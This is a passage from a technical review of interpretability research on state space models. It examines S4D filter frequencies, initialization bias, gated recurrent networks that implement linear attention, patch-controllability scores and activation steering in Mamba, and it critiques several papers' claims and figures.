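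The scores give little reason to prefer one filter over another. A plain convolution without an S4D layer scored 87.66, higher than three of the four S4D networks. Recall equals accuracy in every published row, so the scores appear to be averages over both classes, weighted by class size. On data with these proportions, a classifier that labels every function safe would have a weighted F1 of about 85.5 and an accuracy of about 90 per cent, which is higher than the accuracy of any of the six networks. The networks were trained with extra weight on the vulnerable class, which tends to lower accuracy. The accuracy gap between the best S4D network and S4D alone is about 27 functions in a test set of roughly 2,270.

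Ravikumar and colleagues also cut every function off at 256 tokens, which is only about five cycles of the slowest filter. They did not test whether the slow filter caused the better score, which they could have done by holding the fast filter fixed in the replay network and retraining the rest.

### Frequency is not range

A low dominant frequency is not a reliable sign of long-range memory, though Ravikumar and colleagues interpret it as one. In theory, a single unit with the eigenvalue 0.5 responds most strongly at frequency zero, but its time constant is about 1.4 steps. A unit with the eigenvalue $0.999e^{i\pi/3}$ responds most strongly at 0.17 cycles per step, close to the "short-range" filter in the table, and has a time constant of about 1,000 steps.

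A pure delay is an even clearer case. A filter that copies the input from 1,000 steps ago and one that copies the current input both contain every frequency at equal strength, so only a method that uses more than those strengths can distinguish them. Plotting the filters over time shows the difference. Ravikumar and colleagues did plot their filters over time, but they summarised the plots by peak height and sharpness, not by how long the response lasted.

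Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, raise a different objection in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, which is that a filter can have one sharp peak while most of its energy lies at other frequencies. They replaced the dominant frequency with the spectral centroid, an average of all frequencies weighted by their strength, and combined it with the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency energy. These measures are more robust, but using them still means inferring range from frequency.

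Wu and colleagues analysed CodeSSM, a 12-layer model based on S4D. Each layer has one filter that runs forwards through the code and one that runs backwards, and all channels share both. When they trained the model further on type inference (predicting the types of variables), the forward filters of some early layers moved to higher frequencies, and the model's internal states lost some information about the structure of the code. They concluded that training was pushing the model towards short-range patterns, but that it had too few filters to learn them well.

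To test this, they added a parallel convolution over three neighbouring tokens. They also trained versions with more filters per layer. In the table, higher scores are better, and the first two columns measure how high the model ranks the correct result.

| Version | Code search | Question answering | Type inference (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, one filter per direction | 25.31 | 76.02 | 59.24 |
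| With added convolution | 30.26 | 78.33 | 60.04 |
| 8 filters | 31.30 | 79.80 | 61.22 |
| 1,024 filters | 28.19 | 76.01 | 60.38 |

Inspecting the filters led to better models, which most interpretability studies do not achieve. However, the convolution improved type inference, the task that prompted the diagnosis, by only 0.8 points, and code search by almost 5. The learned filters also changed again, with more of the early ones becoming high-pass, meaning that they favoured fast changes. One would expect the recurrent filters to become slower when short-range patterns have a separate path. They did so behind the replay block, so changing the surrounding layers altered the filters in both studies, but in opposite directions.

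### How much of a filter was there before training

S4D's initial frequencies are set by a formula, so a trained filter may reflect the formula more than the task. In *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models*, Yu, Lyu and colleagues (2024) measured how far the frequencies moved when S4D was trained for 100 passes over a set of images read pixel by pixel. The imaginary parts of its continuous-time eigenvalues, which set the frequencies, changed by 1.43 per cent on average. The real parts, which set the decay rates, changed by about 1,000 times their starting size on average, though a few extreme units may account for much of that.

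The frequencies change little during training because each unit's gradient depends mainly on errors near the unit's own frequency. Yu and colleagues showed that an error's effect on the gradient falls at least as fast as the inverse square of the distance between its frequency and the unit's.

In one illustration, a single unit had to match a target with a large peak at frequency −50, a peak 25 times smaller at +50, and slight noise around zero. When the unit started above about 24.5, it moved to the small peak. When it started lower, it sometimes reached the large peak and sometimes got stuck in the noise, reaching neither. An analyst who saw only the final frequency could mistake an effect of the starting frequency for a feature of the target.

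The 1.43 per cent measurement excludes the step size $\Delta$. Training can still rescale all the frequencies of a channel together by changing $\Delta$, but the ratios between them hardly change.

Yu and colleagues also varied the starting frequencies while keeping the task and training images the same. They trained S4D, without the direct path from input to output, to reproduce photographs of faces pixel by pixel, and then added stripes to the test images. When the network reads an image row by row, horizontal stripes become slow waves and vertical stripes become fast ones. With the standard starting frequencies, the proportion of slow noise that survived was about 17,600 times the proportion of fast noise. With starting frequencies 100 times higher, the ratio was 0.004, meaning that more of the fast noise survived than the slow.

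#### A peak at every image row

Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*, found a pattern in trained filters that comes from the data. On images 32 pixels wide, the filters peaked at lags of 32, 64 and so on. The pixel 32 steps back in the sequence is directly above the current one, so the filters gathered information from a small neighbourhood in the image.

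The starting values make this pattern easy to learn. In the S4D-Lin initialization, unit $n$ has a period of $2/(n\Delta)$ steps. For $\Delta = 0.0625$ the periods are 32, 16, 10.7, 8 and so on, so every unit completes a whole number of cycles in 32 steps. With equal output weights, their waves add up at lags 32, 64 and 96 and mostly cancel in between. These peaks appear only in the sum, because each unit on its own produces a damped wave.

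S4D draws the step sizes at random, so some channels start close to the right value. Solozabal and colleagues examined all 512 channels of a four-layer network and scored each by the most it could amplify any input. Only channels with step sizes in a narrow band scored well above zero, and nearly all of these were in the first layer. Training seems to have largely selected channels that already had a suitable step size.

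The network can fail if no channel has a matching step size. On the longer version of Pathfinder, with images 128 pixels wide, that step size is $2/128$, or about 0.016. The original experiments used step sizes drawn from 0.0001 to 0.01, and S4D-Lin did not learn the task. When Solozabal and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.1, S4D-Lin reached 96.02 per cent accuracy. The data contained the same rhythm both times, so a rhythm missing from a trained filter may still be present in the task.

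A rhythm in the filters also needs careful interpretation, because a peak at lag 32 reflects how the images were flattened into sequences and would be just as useful for telling cats from ships as for telling day from night. The filters had no such peaks on ListOps, where the data have no such rhythm. S4D-Lin reached 64.5 per cent accuracy when trained on images with their pixels in a fixed random order, compared with 90.4 per cent in the normal order.

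Even a conspicuous peak may be unnecessary. Solozabal and colleagues retrained the image network with shorter filters, and it kept its accuracy with only 32 coefficients, which cover lags 0 to 31 and stop one step short of the pixel above. Later layers can extend the reach, so the network may have reached that pixel another way, but it did not need the peak to keep its accuracy.

These results also affect how we interpret the vulnerability study. Its four S4D layers may have started with different random step sizes, and without repeated runs we can't separate the effect of the step sizes from the effect of the neighbouring layers.

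### Recurrent networks that implement attention

Filters describe how a layer weights past inputs, but explaining a whole network also requires explaining the operations around the recurrence. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) explained these operations for a small network with a diagonal linear recurrence and multiplicative gates in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*.

Their network imitated linear self-attention, a simplified form of the mechanism in transformers. From each input $x_t$, linear self-attention computes three vectors: a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. It stores values under their keys and retrieves them with queries:

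$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_tk_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_tq_t.$$

The matrix $v_tk_t^\top$ contains every product of an entry of the value with an entry of the key. Suppose the first input has key $(1,0)$ and value $(2,3)$, and the second has key $(0,1)$ and value $(5,-1)$. Then

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A later query of $(1,0)$, with no new key, returns $(2,3)$, the value stored under the first key.

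The recurrent network does the same in three stages. First, an input gate multiplies pairs of weighted sums of the current input. Four of the gate's outputs are the products $v_1k_1$, $v_1k_2$, $v_2k_1$ and $v_2k_2$. Two more are the entries of the query, each multiplied by a constant 1.

Next, four recurrent units with the multiplier 1 add up the products over time, so together they hold the matrix $S$. Two other recurrent units, with the multiplier 0, hold the current query for one step.

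Finally, an output gate multiplies each entry of $S$ by the matching entry of the query, and a linear readout adds the results. In the example, the first output is $2 \times 1 + 5 \times 0 = 2$ and the second is $3 \times 1 - 1 \times 0 = 3$.

For vectors with $d$ entries, this takes $d^2 + d$ units. A more compact version uses the value as its own key and adjusts the query to compensate, which is possible whenever the value determines the input. The stored matrix is then symmetric, so it needs only $d(d+1)/2$ units. With $d = 4$, the compact version needs 10 units for the matrix and 4 for the query.

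#### What training found

Zucchet and colleagues trained a network with 100 recurrent units to copy the outputs of a randomly chosen attention layer with $d = 4$. Afterwards, they could remove 86 units without changing what the network computed. Of the remaining 14, ten had a multiplier of 1 and four had a multiplier of 0, exactly as in the compact construction.

A linear regression recovered the products of keys and values from the inputs to the ten accumulating units, and the query from the other four, with almost no error. Because the multipliers were 0 and 1, only the computation within a single time step remained to be explained. It uses only sums and products, so it is a polynomial, and its coefficients almost matched those of the attention layer. This comparison is more informative than a low test error because it covers every possible input, not only inputs like those in training.

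This is the best example so far of analysing memory and mixing separately. Because the recurrence was diagonal, analysing the memory only required reading off 14 multipliers. The mixing was tractable because the gates were simple products and the answer was known in advance.

Individual units still did not have unique roles. All ten accumulating units share one multiplier, and diagonal form does not fix the coordinates of units that share an eigenvalue. The gates narrow the choice of coordinates because each unit receives a single product, but many options remain. For example, a unit could total $(v_1+v_2)^2$ instead of $v_1v_2$, and the output gate could recover $v_1v_2$ by combining that total with the totals of $v_1^2$ and $v_2^2$. The regression therefore had to recover the products from the ten units together. The query could also be identified only from its group of four units.

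Diagonal recurrence was not essential for learning the task. In a comparison with $d = 6$, a dense linear recurrence with the same gates did about as well. Multiplication mattered more, since replacing the gates with an ordinary feedforward layer of the same size made the imitation much worse.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained the network on a task that did not involve copying an attention layer. The network received 12 examples of an unknown linear rule and had to apply the rule to a new input. After training, it computed the same function as one step of gradient descent on the examples, which is also the best that one layer of linear attention can do. Its error was 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for the theoretical gradient descent step.

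A gated recurrent unit (GRU) network did best on this task of the architectures compared, although GRU layers cannot implement linear attention. Success at a task that suits attention therefore doesn't show that a network uses attention, and the evidence that it does comes from the trained weights. The networks were also very small, and the construction's parameter count grows with $d^4$, so larger recurrent networks may do something else.

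### Scoring inputs instead of units

A network that classifies medical images has no known solution to compare with its weights, so Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, ask the narrower question of how strongly each image patch influences a recurrent layer. Their analysis is about the patches, and the units appear only as terms in a sum.

Their method borrows the idea of controllability from control theory, which concerns how far an input can move a system's state. For a diagonal recurrence, they give patch $p$ the score

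$$s_p = \sum_n \frac{C_{n,p}^2\,B_{n,p}^2}{1-a_{n,p}^2},$$

averaged over channels, where $a_{n,p}$ is unit $n$'s multiplier at that patch and $B_{n,p}$ and $C_{n,p}$ are its input and output weights. Each term has the same form as the energy score that Padhy and colleagues used to choose units for deletion. Diagonal structure makes it cheap because each unit contributes one fraction. For a dense recurrence, the same quantity requires solving a matrix equation.

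The formula assumes that the multiplier stays the same at all later steps. In Mamba-like models, the multiplier depends on the input and changes from patch to patch. If a unit's multiplier is 0.99 at one patch, the formula gives a total energy of about 50 for that patch (taking $B = C = 1$). If the multiplier is then 0 at the next patch, the state is erased and the true total is 1. The formula is exact only for models with fixed multipliers and weights, such as S4D and the LRU.

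In their experiments, Mabrok and Zafari used a more general version than this one. It follows each patch through the actual sequence of multipliers and also works for dense recurrences. It holds the multipliers and weights fixed, so it still ignores the influence each patch has by helping to set them.

Mabrok and Zafari first measured each patch's influence on the final state only. High scores clustered in the corners of the images, where the scans begin and end, because stable units had lost the information from everywhere else. Although these maps correctly described the final state, they were misleading about the classifier's decision, which is based on the average of the outputs from all positions. They therefore switched to summing each patch's influence on all later outputs.

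On mammograms, photographs of skin lesions and images of blood cells, the maps were diffuse in early layers and more concentrated in later ones, often around the lesion or the suspicious tissue. The evidence is suggestive but consists only of heatmaps and score distributions. A more direct test would compare the effect of removing high-scoring patches with the effect of removing random ones. In later layers, each position also contains information from other parts of the image, so a high score there does not correspond to a single region of the original.

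### Steering through activation subspaces

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, studied combinations of states in Mamba language models. They define an activation subspace as a weighted sum of a layer's hidden states over the tokens of a text, with larger weights for tokens that influence the layer more. They count 768 subspaces per layer in the model with 130 million parameters. The vectors passed between layers also have 768 coordinates, so each "subspace" appears to be one coordinate of such a vector rather than a set of directions, the usual meaning of the term. It is also not a single recurrent unit.

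The researchers looked for a layer that limits the flow of information, using a method that splits the model's weights into sparsely used parts, and identified layer 20 of 24. Within it, they selected 668 subspaces whose activations varied strongly between texts. They set each to zero in turn, and for 435 of them this lowered the accuracy of next-word prediction by at least 2 per cent. To steer the model, they multiplied these 435 by 5 and another 155 by 2. The bottleneck is therefore not narrow, since these subspaces together make up 77 per cent of the layer.

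Mohan and colleagues also looked for circuits, groups of dimensions that carry out part of a task. They copied a circuit's activations from one run into another and measured how far the output shifted towards that of the first run. No circuit was sufficient by itself, and they describe the computation as "distributed rather than modular". Several features also shared the same dimensions. The meaning was in combinations of dimensions, as in the image filters and the gated networks. The accumulator in the adding problem is still the clearest case of a single unit with its own role.

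The steering results are harder to assess. Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks, using settings tuned only on general text. For Mamba, they report an average improvement of 23.32 per cent, but their largest reported improvement is 17.5 per cent, on a test of following instructions. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so either the figures use different scales or one of them is wrong. In a separate comparison on the same test, the steered model scored 72.5 per cent, the same as the original. Steering other layers lowered the score to between 59 and 69 per cent, and steering random subspaces in layer 20 lowered it to 67 per cent.

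That comparison shows that the choice of layer and subspaces matters, since the network performs better when the selected subspaces are amplified than when the others are. It does not show what any of them represents. Mohan and colleagues scaled 590 subspaces at once, so any improvement could come from a few of them, or from a general increase in the layer's influence on the rest of the network.
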